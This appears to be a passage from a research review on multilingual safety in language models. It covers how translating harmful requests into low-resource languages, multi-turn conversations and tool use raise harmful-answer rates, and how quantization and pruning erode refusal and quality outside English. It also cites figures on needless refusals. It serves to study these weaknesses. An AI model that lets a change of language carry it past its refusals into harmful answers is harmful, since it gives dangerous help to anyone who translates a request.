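In 2023, Yong, Menghini and Bach showed that translating harmful requests into low-resource languages got GPT-4 to answer many of them, about as often as far more elaborate attacks did. Deng and colleagues then built MultiJail, a set of 315 harmful English prompts that native speakers translated into nine languages. They found unsafe answers roughly three times as often in low-resource languages as in high-resource ones, according to Ifebi and colleagues' summary. *The Language Barrier* and other studies from 2024 reported similar results, and researchers came to treat translation as an attack in its own right.

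By 2026, translating a harmful request into another language was a weak attack on commercial models. Marx and Dunaiski sent single translated requests to seven of them, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku and DeepSeek-V3, in Afrikaans, Kiswahili, isiXhosa and isiZulu. Only DeepSeek-V3 gave harmful answers to more than 10% of requests in any language, with 17.4% in isiZulu and 13.0% in Kiswahili. Every model had its lowest rate in English, so some gap may remain, but the test used only 47 requests, and 17.4% is about eight harmful answers.

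Marx and Dunaiski contrast these rates with an 83.49% rate of harmful answers for GPT-3.5 in Kiswahili in 2023. This comparison probably overstates the progress. Deng and colleagues ran their prompts both alone and with an added English instruction meant to stop the model from refusing, and a rate this high most likely comes from the prompts with the instruction. The 47 requests were also the ones whose translations scored best on three automatic measures, which may favor short, simple requests.

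The same models gave harmful answers far more often in conversations of several turns, and the argument that poor translation hides the models' weakness is based on these tests. Marx and Dunaiski also support this argument by reporting that languages with better translation scores had more harmful answers (correlations of 0.87 to 0.92). However, isiXhosa and isiZulu had the worst translations and also have the least web text, and a model that understands them poorly would produce the same correlation. Afrikaans and Kiswahili make a better comparison because each makes up 0.0095% of Common Crawl. When native speakers ran the conversations, the models gave harmful answers in 89.4% of cases in Afrikaans, about the same as in English, and 63.3% in Kiswahili. Only one person ran the Kiswahili conversations, so part of the difference may be due to that person's skill.

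### How far the findings carry over to larger models

Most of the evidence so far comes from open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. Lee, Maurya and colleagues (2026) provide the best check on larger models in an appendix to *ROK-FORTRESS*, for which they reran MultiJail on 13 models and collected 81,900 answers. On average, 22.2% of answers were unsafe in English, Chinese, Italian and Vietnamese, compared with 24.5% in Bengali, Swahili and Javanese.

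Three models account for that whole difference. The gap was 17.4 points for Llama-3.1-8B, 9.4 for EXAONE-3.5-7.8B and 8.8 for Mistral Large 3. For the other ten, the gap averaged slightly below zero. GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, among the strongest models at the start of 2026, gave unsafe answers slightly less often in the low-resource languages. Lee and colleagues write that the gap is within 1 point for every model from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, but their own figure for Gemini 3 Pro is 2.8.

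Size alone doesn't close the gap. Mistral Large 3 has 675 billion weights and a gap of almost 9 points, while Gemma-2-9B has a gap of only 0.7. Aziz and colleagues measured a 24-point fall in refusal for the same Gemma model, and two differences between the tests probably explain most of the discrepancy. Lee and colleagues counted unsafe answers, so a confused but harmless reply counted as safe. The only low-resource language in both tests is Swahili, Gemma's strongest. Several of the 13 models might have done worse on a test with Burmese and Yoruba. MultiJail has also been public for years, and developers may have trained or tuned their models on similar prompts.

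Larger models understand low-resource languages much better than smaller ones do. In *Multilingual Refusal Alignment for Safer Large Language Models*, correctness on a scale from 1 to 5 rose from 2.67 to 4.01 in low-resource languages between Llama models with 8 and 70 billion parameters, and from 4.48 to 4.80 in English. Better understanding should reduce the confused answers that make small models hard to assess. Needless refusals also seem to be rarer in commercial models. *HealMed* (2026) put harmless medical questions to four of them in nine languages. GPT-4o declined 2.00% of the questions in Zulu and 1.50% in Swahili, GPT-5.4 declined 0.06% overall, and Gemini-3-Flash declined none.

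Changing the language of a request can make harmful answers less common. In their main experiment, Lee and colleagues tested 14 models in English and Korean, using expert-written attacks about weapons, violence and crime, along with professional translations. Harmful content, scored by severity on a 100-point scale, was 10.2 points lower in Korean. Korean answers were about half as long, which could lower the score, but the pattern held when the researchers recorded only whether each answer was harmful. When they removed the manipulative wording and asked directly, closed models were still slightly safer in Korean, but open models became less safe in Korean than in English. Part of the Korean advantage therefore came from manipulative wording that works best in the language it was written in.

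The language gap is much larger when commercial models can use tools. Nawal and colleagues tested Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4.1 with the page-fetching tool. On average, these models fetched the page for 39.1% of harmful requests in English and 70.9% in Igbo, Swahili, Lao and Haitian Creole, a rise of 32 points. The rate for the four small open models in the study rose by about as much, from 61.7% to 92.1%. Claude Haiku 4.5 went from 21.3% in English to 77.4% in Igbo. The models fetched pages for about 95% of harmless requests in both English and Igbo, so they weren't just fetching more for every kind of request.

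Once they had the page, the small models gave harmful answers less often in the low-resource languages than in English (52.7% against 64.3%), mainly because they misunderstood the requests. The commercial models gave harmful answers more often in the low-resource languages (60.7% against 46.5%). They understood the requests well enough to give useful answers, so failing to refuse did more harm. The researchers had chosen pages that directly assisted with the harmful request, so these rates reflect a bad case rather than a typical one. But in a separate run where the models had to choose a page themselves, they tried to fetch one for 14.9% of harmful requests in English and for 23.9% to 57.9% in the other languages.

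Two newer open models, Qwen-3.5-27B and Gemma-4-31B, did better than the commercial ones on this test. Their average fetching rate rose only from 33.1% to 39.9%. Newer safety training may have narrowed the gap for tool use as well as for plain questions. The four commercial models that Nawal and colleagues tested are not among the 13 that Lee and colleagues ran on MultiJail, so it is unclear whether the gap has closed for GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 or would reappear if they were given a tool and asked in Igbo.

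## Quantization and pruning: loss of quality by language

Compressing a model requires choosing which parts of its weights to preserve, and developers usually guide that choice with English text. Most studies that compare languages after compression measure quality, such as exam scores, translation and next-word prediction, rather than refusal.

### Rounding

The simplest kind of quantization divides each weight by a step size and rounds the result to the nearest whole number. The computer stores the whole numbers and the step, and multiplies them together again when the model runs. Marchisio, Dash and colleagues (2024), in *How Does Quantization Affect Multilingual LLMs?*, give the step as

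Δ = max|W| / (2^(N−1) − 1)

where max|W| is the largest absolute value among the weights that share the step and N is the number of bits. With 4 bits the divisor is 7, so the stored numbers run from −7 to 7. With 8 bits it is 127, which makes the step 18 times finer.

In quantization, one large weight reduces the precision of all the others that share its step. For example, at 4 bits, the weights 0.70, −0.32, 0.18 and 0.04 have a step of 0.10. They are stored as 7, −3, 2 and 0 and restored as 0.70, −0.30, 0.20 and 0, so none is off by more than 0.04. If the first weight is 2.80 instead, the step grows to 0.40, and the restored weights are 2.80, −0.40, 0 and 0. The third weight is now restored as 0, although its original value is still 0.18.

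Group-wise scaling limits this damage by giving each small group of weights its own step. With groups of two, the last two weights get a step of about 0.026 and come back as 0.18 and 0.05. The second weight still shares a step with the large one, so it still comes back as −0.40. With a common group size of 128, storing each step in 16 bits adds only an eighth of a bit per weight.

### How calibration text guides compression

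Rounding each weight to the nearest value keeps the error in the weights small, but the output of the layer matters more. A layer multiplies its weights W by inputs X, which depend on the text the model is reading. Several widely used methods therefore look for compressed weights Ŵ that keep this quantity small on the calibration data:

‖WX − ŴX‖²

GPTQ, a popular quantization method, rounds the weights one column at a time. After rounding each column, it adjusts the remaining columns to compensate for the error (Chimoto, Elhoushi and Bassett, 2026, *Calibrating Beyond English*). The adjustments depend on the matrix XXᵀ, which records how strongly each pair of inputs varies together in the calibration text.

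When GPTQ adjusts weights to compensate for rounding, an adjustment fitted to English text can increase the error in another language. Suppose a layer adds two inputs, each multiplied by its weight, and rounding lowers the first weight by 0.02. If the two inputs are always equal in the English calibration text, GPTQ can raise the second weight by 0.02 and leave the output unchanged. In a Yoruba sentence, one input might be 1 and the other −1. The two changes then add up, and the output is off by 0.04, twice as much as without the adjustment.

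AWQ, another common method, relies less on the calibration text. It uses the text to find the inputs that tend to be largest. Before rounding, it scales up the weights that multiply those inputs, which reduces the rounding error in those weights. It doesn't adjust other weights to compensate for rounding error.

Pruning methods have the same problem in selecting which weights to remove. Wanda scores each weight by its absolute value times the size of its input on the calibration text, |W|·‖X‖, and removes the weights with the lowest scores. A weight of 0.1 with an input of size 5 scores 0.5, and a weight of 0.2 with an input of size 1 scores 0.2, so Wanda removes the second. If the second weight's input has size 10 on Yoruba text, its score there would be 2, and Wanda would have removed a weight that matters a lot for Yoruba. SparseGPT uses a related score and, like GPTQ, adjusts the remaining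 weights.

Zeng, Xu and colleagues (2024) argue in *Multilingual Brain Surgeon* that training should leave a model's weights closer to the best setting for English than to the best one for Igbo, because it minimizes total error over text that is mostly in a few large languages. Compression then moves the weights away from their trained values, and calibrating on English favors changes that do little harm to English. This argument is an intuition about the shape of the error, not a proof, and it matters less if the inputs inside the model are similar across languages.

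### The first broad test of quantized models

Marchisio's group at the AI company Cohere tested four of the company's multilingual models: Command R+ with 103 billion weights, Command R with 35 billion, and versions of Aya 23 with 35 and 8 billion. Their main tests covered English and nine other languages, none of them low-resource by the Common Crawl cut-offs. They measured general knowledge, mathematics, translation and whether a model answered in the language the user wanted, and reported the relative change in each score. For methods that needed calibration data, they used 128 English samples.

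At 8 bits the models lost very little quality. Rounding only the weights lowered the 103B model's scores outside English by 0.2% on average. One 8-bit version of the 35B model, with both weights and activations rounded, improved by 1.3%, mainly because it answered in the requested language more often.

Differences between languages appeared at 4 bits. With the simplest 4-bit version, which uses one step size per column of weights, the 103B model lost an average of 1.9% in Arabic, Japanese, Korean and Chinese and 0.7% in five Latin-script languages, excluding mathematics. The two groups overlap, since Italian lost 1.2% and Arabic 1.0%. The five Latin-script languages are all Indo-European, like English, so script may not be the cause. Group-wise scaling reduced the average losses to 0.7% in the first group and 0.4% in the Latin-script group.

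The comparison with English uses only the tests that exist in English, this time including mathematics:

| Model and 4-bit method | English | Other Latin-script languages | All languages except English |
|---|---|---|---|
| 103B, one step per column | −3.7% | −3.9% | −4.3% |
| 103B, group-wise | −2.0% | −0.9% | −1.5% |
| 35B, group-wise | −1.2% | −4.8% | −5.2% |

In the middle row, English lost more than the other languages did on average, so at least one language with less training text than English must have lost less. This counts against the strong form of the hypothesis, that a language with less training text always loses more. But the difference is only half a percentage point, and the bottom row shows a much larger difference in the opposite direction.

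Almost all of the gap in the 35B model comes from mathematics, where it lost 13.1% outside English and 2.2% in English. On general knowledge, it lost 2.0% outside English and 1.8% in English. The mathematics gap also appears in absolute points. Scores outside English fell by 6.5 points, from 49.8 to 43.3, while the English score fell by at most 2.2 points. One plausible reason for the gap is that a solution takes many steps, and a small error in any of them can spoil the answer.

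In the same study, native-level speakers compared the 103B model's answers at full precision and at 4 bits with group-wise scaling, using 150 difficult prompts in each of five languages. The reported loss was 16.0% in Japanese, compared with 1.7% on the automatic tests, and 16.6% in French, compared with 0.3%. Marchisio and colleagues conclude that automatic tests severely underestimate the damage.

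People may indeed notice more, but the two percentages measure different things. The human figure is based on how often raters preferred the quantized model. A loss of 16.0% means it won 42% of the comparisons instead of the 50% expected from two equal models, not that its answers were 16% worse. With 150 prompts, chance alone could move the figure by up to about 16 points in either direction, which may be why Japanese raters seemed to prefer the 8-bit model to the original by 7.4%.

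The human ratings showed similar losses for non-Latin scripts (10.3% for Japanese and Korean) and Latin scripts (10.6% for French and Spanish). English lost 7.4% on the same prompts. On a second, easier set, English lost 10.0%, more than any of the other four languages. When GPT-4 replaced the human raters for the simplest 4-bit version, French and Spanish lost more than Japanese and Korean (31.6% against 20.2%), but a separate automatic scorer found a larger loss for Japanese and Korean. The human ratings are too noisy to rule out a script gap of several points, but they don't support the idea that the gap on automatic tests carries over to open-ended answers.

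Newer and smaller models also show uneven losses. *The Multilingual Quantization Tax* (2026) compares 4-bit versions of small models in eight languages on a knowledge test with ten options per question. Qwen 3.5 4B gained 0.2% in English but lost 3.6% in Chinese, one of the languages its training relied on most. In Hindi and Yoruba it scored 3.6%, well below the 10% expected from guessing. Such a low score suggests the model often failed to give a valid answer, so changes in those languages are a poor measure of how much knowledge quantization destroyed.

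### A null result for Norwegian

Borgersen and Goodwin (2025) seem to contradict these findings in *English K_Quantization of LLMs Does Not Disproportionately Diminish Multilingual Performance*. They studied k-quantization, which many people use to run models on their own computers. It uses a calibration text to estimate how much each weight matters, then preserves the important weights more accurately. The usual text is mostly English. Borgersen and Goodwin translated it into Norwegian and Malayalam with GPT-4o, then used each of the three versions to compress Llama 3.3 70B from 131 gigabytes to 38, 29 or 23.

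Each model was tested in English and Norwegian on 2,000 multiple-choice questions and a set of free-form ones. On the multiple-choice questions, no difference between calibration languages came close to significance (the lowest p-value was 0.24). On the free-form questions in English, the smallest models calibrated in Norwegian and Malayalam differed from the smallest one calibrated in English, with p-values below 0.05. Neither result met the threshold of about 0.004 (0.05/12) after correction for twelve comparisons.

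The title of Borgersen and Goodwin's paper goes further than the study's design can support. Their significance tests compare models calibrated in different languages, so they don't test whether quantization reduced quality more in Norwegian than in English. Even if 4-bit rounding harmed Norwegian more regardless of the calibration text, all the tests could still have produced the same results.

The study would also have missed a small effect of the calibration language. At an accuracy of 80%, the standard error on 2,000 questions is about 0.9 points. After the correction for twelve comparisons, the study could reliably detect only true differences above 3 points. Many of the losses in the Cohere models were smaller than that. Norwegian is also a favorable case because it is closely related to English and uses the same script. In addition, the multiple-choice test required the model to pick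 a valid option with its first token, so it could not lose points by rambling or switching languages.

The result makes it unlikely that calibration language has a large effect on a 70-billion-weight model in a language this close to English. The study used Malayalam, which is much further from English, only as calibration text, so it doesn't show how well compressed models answer in Malayalam.

### Calibrating in several languages

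Chimoto and colleagues tested a wider range of languages: English, French, Chinese and seven African languages. They compressed Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B to 4 bits with GPTQ and AWQ. For each method, they kept the amount of calibration text constant and changed only its language. Their main measure was perplexity.

Perplexities are hard to compare between languages, because a model splits some languages into many more tokens than others. The relative rise within each language is a fairer comparison. These rises for Llama, calculated from the published perplexities on Wikipedia text, compare each 4-bit version with full precision:

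| Language | Rounding without calibration | GPTQ, English text | GPTQ, ten-language mix |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 14% | 13% | 12% |
| French | 11% | 17% | 9% |
| Chinese | 16% | 29% | 13% |
| Swahili | 20% | 34% | 11% |
| Yoruba | 24% | 28% | 12% |
| Igbo | 33% | 66% | 27% |
| Hausa | 42% | 73% | 30% |

The rounding in the first column uses no calibration text, yet Hausa still lost three times as much as English, so English calibration can't fully explain the gap. GPTQ with English text made things worse in every language except English, as the two-input example suggests it could. Using an equal number of samples from each of ten languages brought Swahili and Yoruba level with English but left a clear gap for Igbo and Hausa.

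Averaged over all ten languages, perplexity was 15.8 at full precision, 19.6 with uncalibrated rounding, 21.6 with English-calibrated GPTQ and 18.1 with the mix. GPTQ is designed to beat simple rounding, but surprisingly it barely did so even in English. This may have been a poor run of the method, in which case the table exaggerates the harm from English calibration. The average also gives a lot of weight to isiXhosa, whose perplexity was 69 before compression.

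Matching the calibration text to the language did not always help. Swahili text gave the worst GPTQ result, an average of 24.9, and did worse than English text even on Swahili. But isiXhosa text did better than English text in most of the ten languages. Chimoto and colleagues attribute the poor Swahili result to a narrower range of activity inside the model on the Swahili calibration sample than on the test texts. A varied mix covers more of the extreme values, and adding computer code and mathematics to it lowered perplexity slightly further.

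AWQ was much less sensitive to the calibration text, and its average perplexity for Llama stayed between 14.5 and 15.0. It picked out the same important inputs in every language, and only their size varied. However, all of AWQ's averages are below the full-precision model's 15.8, which is odd for a method that discards information. Something else may have differed between the AWQ and full-precision runs, so it is safer to compare the AWQ results only with one another.

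The improvements in perplexity did not lead to clear improvements on tasks. On a multilingual knowledge exam, GPTQ-compressed Llama scored 48.9% with English calibration and 50.2% with the ten-language mix, with a standard error of about 1.1 points on each. Scores on a test of logical inference were practically identical. In the Norwegian results, calibration language also made no detectable difference to correct answers. A mix is still a sensible default, because it requires no more resources than English text and its English perplexity was no worse in any of the table's measurements.

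A developer can also try to repair a model after compressing it. Thomas (2026), in *Language-Conditional Dequantization*, rounded two models with about 3 billion weights to 3 bits with GPTQ and found that perplexity worsened two to four times as much in other languages as in English. He then trained a small correction for each language, which increased the number of weights by 0.12% and took less than 20 minutes on one processor. For languages in non-Latin scripts, the corrections recovered 70% to 83% of the perplexity gap. They recovered only 17% to 28% of the gap in accuracy on the knowledge exam.

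### Pruning with and without retraining

The earliest studies of pruning across languages found that it sometimes helped. In *The Low-Resource Double Bind*, Ahia, Kreutzer and Hooker (2021) trained separate models to translate from English into Yoruba, Igbo, Hausa and German. The title refers to communities with both little text in their language and little money for computing. The researchers gradually removed the smallest weights during training so that the remaining ones could adapt.

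With 50% to 80% of the weights removed, each model kept at least 95% of its translation score, and the Hausa model did as well as before or slightly better at 70% and 80%. When all four languages had the same 200,000 sentence pairs for training, their scores on common sentences fell at a similar rate. Scores fell more on randomly sampled sentences, which included more unusual ones. But the training data came from religious magazines, and on text very unlike it, the pruned models did better than the full ones. Ahia and colleagues suggest that pruning keeps a model from memorizing rare details that don't carry over to new text.

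Ogueji, Ahia and colleagues (2022) found a similar reversal in *Intriguing Properties of Compression on Multilingual Models*. They pruned mBERT, an early multilingual model, while fine-tuning it to find names of people, places and organizations in 40 languages. Moderate pruning improved performance in 26 of the languages, including Javanese, Burmese and Yoruba, which had only 100 training sentences each. Above about 70% pruning, performance fell most in the languages with the fewest training sentences.

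Results were worse without retraining. In *What Do Compressed Multilingual Machine Translation Models Forget?*, Mohammadshahi, Nikoulina and colleagues (2022) removed the smallest 30% of weights from a translation model with 12 billion weights. The model's average score over about 3,700 language pairs fell by 6.6%. Pairs with little training text lost more than others, and translation quality collapsed for some of them, while a few pairs with a moderate amount of text improved. Some of the failed translations were in the wrong language, and others were unrelated to the source sentence. Rounding the original model's weights to 8 bits shrank it far more than pruning did and lowered the average score by only 0.6%, although scores for a few pairs still dropped sharply.

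Retraining probably explains some of the difference, since it lets the remaining weights compensate for the removed ones. Developers usually prune today's large models without retraining because of the expense, so the less encouraging result is the more relevant one, and the calibration text matters more.

### The language of calibration text in pruning

Zeng and colleagues tested their repair on BLOOM, an open multilingual model with 7.1 billion weights. They divided 256 calibration segments among 20 languages in proportion to each language's share of the training data. English got 87 and the ten smallest languages got one each. They also tried equal shares. The table shows the average perplexity after compression:

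| Method | English only | By training share | Equal shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wanda, half the weights removed | 64.7 | 26.3 | 25.0 |
| SparseGPT, half the weights removed | 59.8 | 23.8 | 22.6 |
| GPTQ, 3 bits | 31.2 | 24.3 | 23.2 |

A single segment in each small language was enough to produce most of the improvement. English perplexity was also slightly lower with the multilingual mix than with English text alone. Equal shares gave lower average perplexity than the proportional shares that the researchers' theory recommends, though an average that counts every language equally is bound to favor equal shares.

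Calibrating on a single language gave some support to the rest of the paper's argument. Using only English text seriously damaged quality in Marathi and Gujarati, while using only Igbo text did comparatively little damage to the other languages. Languages tended to lose less quality when the model's internal activity on them resembled its activity on the calibration language. Task accuracy changed much less than perplexity. With Wanda pruning, switching from English text to the proportional mix more than halved perplexity but raised accuracy only from 55.4% to 55.5%.

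Kurz, Chen and colleagues (2026; first posted in 2024) studied this mismatch on a larger scale in *On the Limitations of Language-targeted Pruning*. They removed half the weights from Llama 3 and Aya 23 models, calibrating in each of seven languages. Calibration text in the target language almost always gave the lowest perplexity. When they pruned Llama 3 8B with SparseGPT, Swahili perplexity rose from 11.6 to 33.6 with English calibration but only to 16.1 with Swahili calibration. English perplexity rose from 10.2 to 14.9 with English calibration. With calibration in the same language, the relative rise was slightly smaller in Swahili (39%) than in English (46%). For this model, method and measure, nearly all of Swahili's extra loss came from the choice of calibration text.

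The best calibration language for a task was much harder to predict. Text in the target language gave the best score in 58% of comparisons for Llama and 46% for Aya. In one case, Llama 3 8B pruned with SparseGPT scored 48.2% on an English knowledge exam after calibration in Russian, but 38.5% after calibration in English. *Frequency Matters* (2026) similarly reports better scores on a Spanish exam after calibration in Chinese than in Spanish.

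Kurz and colleagues explain this by distinguishing features specific to one language from features that languages share. Calibrating on target-language text helps preserve the language-specific features, which matter for fluent wording. It does little for the shared features, which the researchers link to knowledge and reasoning, and pruning damages those about equally whatever the calibration language. This explanation fits their measurements, but developers can't use it to choose a calibration text. In at least one setting, Llama 3 8B with SparseGPT, calibrating on a mix of all seven languages raised reading-comprehension scores by 9 to 19 points over English calibration in all six languages tested, including English.

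The task scores can't show whether pruning hurt English or the other languages more. The unpruned Llama 3 8B scored only 42.1% on the English reading test, while most of its pruned versions scored above 60%. Pruning is unlikely to have improved its reading that much, so the unpruned model probably scored low because of the test's format.

The largest added loss in any of these studies comes from expert pruning, a newer kind of pruning for mixture-of-experts models. In these models, which include many recent open ones, each layer contains dozens or hundreds of small networks called experts, and a router sends each token to a few of them. Expert pruning deletes whole experts to save memory. In *English Calibration Erodes Lithuanian in Expert-Pruned Mixture-of-Experts Language Models*, Rasymas and Kvedaras (2026) applied a method called REAP to four such models with 26 to 35 billion parameters.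 REAP scores each expert by how much weight the router gives it and how large its output is, averaged over the calibration tokens that reach it, and deletes the experts with the lowest scores.

Lithuanian makes up 0.17% of Common Crawl, so it is a medium-resource language by the usual cut-off. When Rasymas and Kvedaras deleted a quarter of the experts from mixture-of-experts models using English calibration, the models lost a median of 1.7 points on a reading test in English and 21.4 points in Lithuanian. One version of Qwen3-30B fell from 94.3% to 93.3% in English and from 89.9% to 22.3% in Lithuanian, below the 25% expected from guessing. A developer who tested it only in English would have seen just the one-point loss. The starting scores in the two languages were close, so floor and ceiling effects can't explain the difference.

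The average gap between the languages' losses was 23.5 points with English calibration, 5.6 with a half-and-half mix and 3.0 with Lithuanian text. On average, the models scored 2.5 points higher in English reading with Lithuanian calibration than with English calibration, although they became slightly worse at predicting English text. A small gap remained even on questions that a model had answered correctly in both languages before pruning, so the gap wasn't simply a result of Lithuanian scores starting lower.

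English and Lithuanian calibration kept 90% to 94% of the same experts, so most of the damage came from losing a few experts. In the last layers, just eight experts received 55% to 72% of the models' selections for Lithuanian, compared with 19% to 39% for English. Deleting one of those eight harms Lithuanian far more than English. Rounding spreads its errors over all the weights, whereas pruning can remove an expert that a language depends on. This may be why the calibration language mattered so much here but little for Norwegian.

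Rasymas and Kvedaras note that earlier studies of expert pruning mostly found English calibration good enough, but those studies focused on high-resource languages. Better calibration text also helps only up to a point. With half the experts removed, even models calibrated in Lithuanian lost 6 to 15 points in Lithuanian, and Gemma 4 scored no better than chance on the Lithuanian reading test with every calibration text tested.

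## Quantization and the refusal of harmful requests

Exam scores and perplexity don't measure how compression affects refusal. Al Hakim, Wicaksono and Koto (2026) give the most detailed comparison across languages in *Preserving Fairness and Safety in Quantized LLMs Through Critical Weight Protection*. They compressed Gemma-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B with five methods. GPTQ and AWQ, which use calibration text to limit the damage from rounding, stored the weights in 4 bits. FP8, LLM.int8() and SmoothQuant stored both the weights and the activations (the numbers that pass between layers) in 8 bits.

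Each version responded to MultiJail's 315 harmful requests in English, Korean and Arabic, in three runs with different random seeds. Another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, labeled each response as safe, unsafe or invalid. Refusals counted as safe, and nonsense or irrelevant text as invalid.

### Safe answers before and after compression

AWQ lowered Llama's share of safe answers in all three languages:

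| Llama-3.1-8B | English | Korean | Arabic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe at 16 bits | 83.3% | 15.2% | 31.9% |
| Safe at 4 bits (AWQ) | 80.6% | 9.6% | 24.7% |
| Change in points | −2.6 | −5.6 | −7.2 |
| Relative change in safe answers | −3% | −37% | −23% |
| Relative change in all other answers | +16% | +7% | +11% |
| Change in log-odds of a safe answer | −0.18 | −0.52 | −0.36 |

After quantization, the share of safe answers fell least in English, whether measured in percentage points, relative change or log-odds. Arabic had the largest drop in points, 4.6 more than English, while Korean dropped 3.0 points more than English. Korean had the largest drop in relative change and log-odds because its share of safe answers was so low to begin with. The order reverses when relative change is calculated from unsafe answers instead, because English had few of them before quantization.

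Assuming the runs were independent, the variation between them gives these added losses standard errors of about 5.6 points for Korean and 2.9 for Arabic, so neither loss is clearly different from zero.

The result is clearer for Qwen quantized with GPTQ. Its share of safe answers fell by 0.1 points in English (from 87.1% to 87.0%), 6.8 in Korean (81.3% to 74.5%) and 9.1 in Arabic (81.4% to 72.3%). The three languages started at similar levels, so floor effects can't explain the difference. The additional losses in Korean and Arabic, relative to English, are each more than three times their standard errors. The English tests showed little sign of these losses. Qwen's accuracy on SafetyBench, a multiple-choice safety test, fell by only 2.3 points, and its win rate on AlpacaEval, a test of general helpfulness, rose slightly.

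The 8-bit methods had much less effect. With one failed combination excluded, they lowered the share of safe answers by an average of 0.1 points in English, 1.1 in Korean and 1.5 in Arabic. Al Hakim and colleagues conclude that dynamic methods, which set the scale for rounding activations while the model runs, are more stable than static ones. The number of bits probably matters more, because both of their dynamic methods use 8 bits, while the static methods GPTQ and AWQ use 4. SmoothQuant, a static method that uses 8 bits, was nearly as stable as the dynamic methods on Llama and Qwen.

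The failed combination, Gemma with SmoothQuant, produced almost nothing but nonsense. On MultiJail, 99.8% of its English answers were invalid and none were unsafe. Two other English tests had no category for nonsense, and their classifiers counted every answer from this model as a successful attack.

### Harmful answers and garbled ones

An answer that is no longer safe after quantization may be either harmful or invalid, and an appendix to the study reports the share of each. The table shows changes in percentage points for the 4-bit versions.

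| Model and method | English safe | Korean safe | Korean unsafe | Korean invalid | Arabic safe | Arabic unsafe | Arabic invalid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, AWQ | +0.7 | −5.6 | +4.1 | +1.9 | −1.2 | +1.2 | −0.6 |
| Gemma, GPTQ | +0.5 | −7.0 | +5.7 | +1.5 | −1.4 | −1.4 | +2.5 |
| Llama, AWQ | −2.6 | −5.6 | −3.9 | +9.5 | −7.2 | −10.3 | +17.8 |
| Llama, GPTQ | −4.6 | −8.4 | −5.8 | +14.1 | −16.5 | −6.1 | +22.8 |
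| Qwen, AWQ | +0.6 | −1.1 | +1.0 | +0.2 | −3.8 | +1.4 | +2.4 |
| Qwen, GPTQ | −0.1 | −6.8 | +3.2 | +3.6 | −9.1 | +3.1 | +6.0 |

In every row, Korean and Arabic lost more safe answers than English did. But compressed Llama also gave fewer harmful answers in both languages, because its answers mostly stopped making sense. With AWQ, Llama's harmful answers rose by 1.5 points in English and fell by 10.3 in Arabic. Judged by harmful answers alone, Llama became slightly worse in English and much better in Arabic, which is the opposite of what the safe answers suggest.

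Gemma's Korean results are the best evidence that compression damaged a model's ability to refuse, since most of the lost safe answers became harmful ones. For Qwen under GPTQ, harmful answers account for only about half of the lost safe answers in Korean and a third in Arabic. Harmful answers rose by about three percentage points in each language, or ten of the 315 requests.

Averaged over all six rows, harmful answers rose by 0.5 points in English and 0.7 in Korean and fell by 2.0 in Arabic. Without Llama, they fell by 0.4 points in English and rose by 3.5 in Korean and 1.1 in Arabic. The study therefore supports a modest added loss of safety in Korean for two of the three models, with weaker evidence for Arabic. It is also unclear how reliable these changes are, because the published standard deviations for unsafe answers are identical to those for safe answers in every row, which looks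 like a copying error.

The Llama results are suspect for other reasons too. Even at 16 bits, 58% of Llama's Korean answers were invalid, with a standard deviation of 13 percentage points across the three runs. Random sampling of answers to 315 fixed requests should produce a standard deviation of at most 3 points, so something else probably differed between runs. Aziz and colleagues, using a different judge and different prompts, found that the same model refused half of harmful requests in Korean.

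Llama's 16.5-point loss in Arabic under GPTQ, the largest in the study, is poor evidence about GPTQ or about refusal, because the compressed model also did badly in English and GPTQ doesn't normally do this to Llama. The model's English SafetyBench accuracy fell from 76.5% to 34.7%, about the score of the Gemma version that produced only nonsense (35.8%). But its AlpacaEval win rate fell by just one point, so the fault may have affected multiple-choice questions more than ordinary answers. When Von Rad, Cao and Geiger (2026) compressed the same model with the same method in *UNICOMP*, its accuracy on an English knowledge exam stayed at 61.4%.

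Results from von Rad and colleagues also make a loss of comprehension more plausible. Their GPTQ version kept its score on an English exam but fell from 56.0% to 49.3% on a multilingual one. The AWQ version fell only to 54.2% on the multilingual exam.

Al Hakim and colleagues found something similar in their tests of social bias. When a passage contained the answer to a question, quantizing Llama with AWQ lowered its accuracy from 71.8% to 60.9% in Turkish but only from 82.9% to 80.7% in English. Its measured bias on those questions hardly changed in either language. On a different bias test, which compares the probabilities of stereotyped sentences, scores moved more in English than in French, so English isn't more robust for every behavior.

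Korean and Arabic are medium-resource languages, not low-resource ones, by their share of Common Crawl. The study left out Bengali, Swahili and Javanese, which are also in MultiJail but have far less text.

### Keeping some weights at 16 bits

Al Hakim and colleagues propose a repair called critical weight protection, which rounds only the weights that seem to matter least for safety and fairness. It begins by measuring how sensitive a model's loss is to each weight. The loss is a number that training tries to reduce, and its gradient measures how quickly the loss changes as the weight changes. Squaring the gradient and averaging over a set of examples gives the sensitivity I. The safety score of a weight is

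S = I(safety) − β · I(general)

The safety term uses AdvBench, a collection of harmful requests, and the general term uses ordinary instructions. In the main experiments, β is 1 and each sensitivity is calculated from 128 examples. A similar score for fairness uses sentences about social stereotypes and text from Wikipedia. The method adds the safety and fairness scores, keeps the highest-scoring weights at 16 bits and rounds the rest to 4 bits with AWQ.

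The subtraction gives higher scores to weights that matter more for safety than for ordinary requests. Suppose one weight has a sensitivity of 0.9 on harmful requests and 0.2 on ordinary ones, while another has 1.5 and 1.4. The first scores 0.7 and the second 0.1, so the method would round the second weight first, even though the safety loss is more sensitive to it.

In the main experiments, the method kept 60% of the weights at 16 bits, for an average of 11.2 bits per weight. At that average, a model with 8 billion weights takes up about 11 gigabytes, compared with 8 gigabytes at 8 bits and 4 at plain 4-bit storage. Since the 8-bit methods changed safety so little, a developer who wants to preserve refusal could use one of them instead and save more memory.

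The repair also made safe answers more common than they had been in the uncompressed models. Llama's share of safe answers rose from 15.2% to 66.1% in Korean and from 31.9% to 89.1% in Arabic. Qwen gained about 8 points in each language, and Gemma gained 4 to 5.

Protecting weights from rounding should bring a model closer to the original, so it can't easily explain gains this large over the original. Uncompressed Llama gave safe answers to 15.2% of Korean requests and unsafe answers to 26.3%. Even if every unsafe answer had become safe, the gain would have been only 26.3 points, so at least 24 of the 51 points gained must have come from answers that were invalid before. The scoring used only English text, which makes the improvement in Korean even more surprising. One possible explanation is a difference in how the researchers formatted the requests or generated the answers. Another is that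 rounding the remaining weights happened to make refusal more likely.

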